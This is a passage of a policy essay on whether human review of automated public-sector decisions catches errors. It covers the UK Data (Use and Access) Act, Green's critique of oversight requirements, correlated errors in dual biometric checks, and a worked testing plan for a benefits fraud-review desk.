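Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

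The new test matters less than the old one did, because British organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These particular safeguards do not apply if a caseworker's involvement is meaningful, so an office has an incentive to describe a quick click as meaningful. The claimant never sees the click and can hardly prove otherwise. The time spent on each file and the number of wrong flags that caseworkers reject would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than a signature.

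### The argument against relying on a signature

All these rules assume that a human in the right position, with the right powers, protects people from the machine's errors. The case against that assumption has four premises:

1. Human oversight protects people from a machine's errors only if overseers catch them.
2. To catch an error, an overseer has to look at something other than the machine's answer.
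3. People look less as the machine becomes more reliable, their workload grows and similar cases repeat.
4. Making people aware of this does little about the errors that the machine does not flag.

If all four hold, a trained, well-informed person who approves a reliable machine's output at high volume will catch few of its mistakes.

The second premise is well supported but understates the difficulty, since people who look can still accept a wrong answer, as some students with the spacecraft aid did. For the third premise, the experiments with simulated gauges give good evidence on reliability and competing tasks, but the evidence on repetition is less clear because fading attention, habit and justified trust are hard to separate. The fourth premise rests mainly on Skitka's second study and does not apply to practice with missed faults, which made students more watchful.

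The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* makes a related claim, that more capable systems are harder to supervise. The World Economic Forum article adds that overseers lose the skill they need as the machine does the work that gave them practice. Even if both are right, people may not be worse off. Suppose that software makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, missing 20. A better version makes 10 errors, and the reviewers, now less watchful, catch only 20 per cent, missing eight. Fewer people suffer from an error, even though oversight is much weaker. The danger is greater when the machine improves only a little, or improves on ordinary cases but not on those with the worst consequences.

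In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) used this kind of evidence to assess 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to the human overseer. The High Court's use of Lee Castleton's signature against him in the Horizon case partly resembles this shift of responsibility.

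Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Agencies could still use human reviewers, but could cite them as a safeguard only after testing them.

### What reviewers do besides catching errors

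Critics mostly attack the first premise by pointing to other ways human overseers protect people. In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) identifies both the claim that oversight reduces bias and error, which Green disputes, and the claim that it provides accountability by making particular people responsible. For example, a claimant can complain about a caseworker, and a tribunal can question the caseworker.

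This kind of accountability is worth having only if the person who answers for a decision could have changed it. If an office allows a caseworker two minutes per file, questioning her will reveal little beyond the time limit, and it would be more useful to question the manager who set it.

A route of appeal is a stronger reply, because it avoids much of the problem with routine review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that half of the people wrongly treated appeal, as do 1 per cent of the others. The office then receives about 15 appeals, of which 5 are justified. A reviewer who finds an error in one file out of three has good reason to keep looking, whereas someone checking every decision would find one in 100 at best. The claimant also tells the reviewer where to look. However, the five wrongly treated people who did not appeal are not helped, and claimants who are resigned,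 ill or unable to find old payslips are the least likely to appeal.

The third reply is that a human may know something about the individual case that is missing from the machine's data. A caseworker who has spoken to the claimant, for example, may know that she moved out in March. Overseers can have this knowledge only if their job allows them to get it. Someone who sees only the data the software uses has little to add.

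These are good reasons to keep people in the process, particularly for appeals and for cases with facts the software lacks. They do not justify counting a signature on every file as protection against errors. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, comes close to accepting this in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which advises that the less a person can oversee a system, the more verification and governance the system needs.

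### Do two separate confirmations work better?

In Skitka's cockpit, a second person made no significant difference, but those students sat together and could leave the gauges to each other. The biometric rule requires each person to verify the match separately. The benefit depends on whether their mistakes are separate too. If each wrongly confirms a share *m* of false matches, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both confirm is

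*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 30 per cent and the two people's mistakes are unrelated, both would confirm 9 per cent of false matches. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, both would confirm 19.5 per cent. If they always made the same mistakes, both would confirm 30 per cent, the same share as one person checking alone.

Separate checks prevent some causes of correlated errors, such as copying a colleague's answer, but not others. Both people see the same blurred photograph next to the same suggested face, both know that the system has flagged it as a match, and each may take less care because someone else will check. The recital behind the rule allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that it may be enough for the system to log their verifications separately. But separate log entries do not show that the second person decided without seeing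 the first person's answer. The draft European standard includes a clause on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, which could close this gap.

An organisation can measure the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes by planting false matches. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 60 of 200 planted matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 18 matches should be wrongly confirmed by both. If the number is 45, most of the expected benefit of a second reviewer is lost.

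Having two people check each match guards only against false matches, even if they judge independently. Neither of them sees a wanted person's face if the system failed to flag it. Requiring both to confirm also blocks more correct matches than a single check would. If each reviewer independently accepts 90 per cent of correct matches, both will accept only 81 per cent.

### A plan for one fraud-review desk

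Suppose a benefits office in an EU country has software that checks 10,000 claims a month and flags 300. Two-thirds of the flags are correct, as in the British pilot. Leaving a wrong payment in place counts as one unit of loss, and stopping a correct payment counts as four. The table compares the monthly loss under two rules that need no reviewer with the loss under two possible review desks, excluding the cost of staff time.

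| Policy | Right flags dropped | Wrong flags confirmed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Ignore every flag | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Desk that confirms 90% of right flags and 30% of wrong ones | 20 | 30 | 140 |
| Desk that confirms 90% of right flags and 60% of wrong ones | 20 | 60 | 260 |

The fourth policy is worse than switching the software off, even though a person has signed every decision. If the desk confirms 90 per cent of correct flags, it must confirm fewer than 45 per cent of wrong ones to do better than ignoring every flag. The office can write this threshold down as its definition of failure before it starts.

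Caseworkers review all 300 flagged claims before any payment stops. Each month the office adds 20 fictional claims that are flagged but sound, with the evidence that clears them somewhere in the file. Another queue, which shows no labels, holds 150 unflagged claims chosen at random, 10 fictional claims with errors that the software has supposedly missed, and 30 of the 300 flagged claims. Caseworkers explain a random tenth of their decisions, whether or not they agreed with the software.

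A team that does not report to the desk's manager reinvestigates 30 closed cases a month, some confirmed and some cleared, and contacts employers or landlords where necessary. It compares results between groups of claimants to detect selective adherence. It also checks the assumption that the desk confirms 90 per cent of correct flags. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the limit for wrong flags falls from 45 to 35 per cent.

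Reading the 480 files at 20 minutes each takes 160 hours a month, and thirty reinvestigations at two hours each add 60. If the office will pay for only 80 hours of reading, each file gets ten minutes. Before it blames the caseworkers, the office should check whether anyone can read a file in that time.

| What the office measures each quarter | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|
| Planted wrong flags that caseworkers confirm, out of 60 | 36 or more |
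| Planted errors in unflagged claims that they find, out of 30 | Fewer than 15 |
| Wrong flags confirmed in reinvestigated cases | Clearly more than in the planted cases, or clearly more for one group of claimants |

If 36 of 60 are confirmed, the low end of the 95 per cent interval is about 46 per cent, which is above the limit. If 18 or fewer are confirmed, the high end is at most about 43 per cent and the desk passes. Any number in between is inconclusive, and the office should keep testing. The limit of 15 for unflagged claims is a matter of judgement, but the office should set it in advance.

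The queue without labels also shows how much the flag influences caseworkers. If they find fault with 65 per cent of the flagged claims when they cannot see the flag and 80 per cent when they can, the flag has changed some of their answers. That may be an improvement, since a flag is evidence, but only the reinvestigations can show whether the additional findings of fault were correct.

The same queue can also reveal errors the software misses, which caseworkers would not find by checking flagged claims, however carefully. Suppose that in one quarter caseworkers find 9 real errors among 450 unflagged claims, and 15 of the 30 planted errors. If they miss real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 18 of the 450 claims, or 4 per cent, contained real errors. Across 9,700 unflagged claims a month, that is nearly 390 wrong payments, almost twice as many as the software catches.

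If the desk fails the test on wrong flags, the office should stop suspending payments because of flags until the desk passes a retest. Someone other than the desk's manager should have the power to order this. The office can still investigate flagged claims while it keeps paying the claimants.
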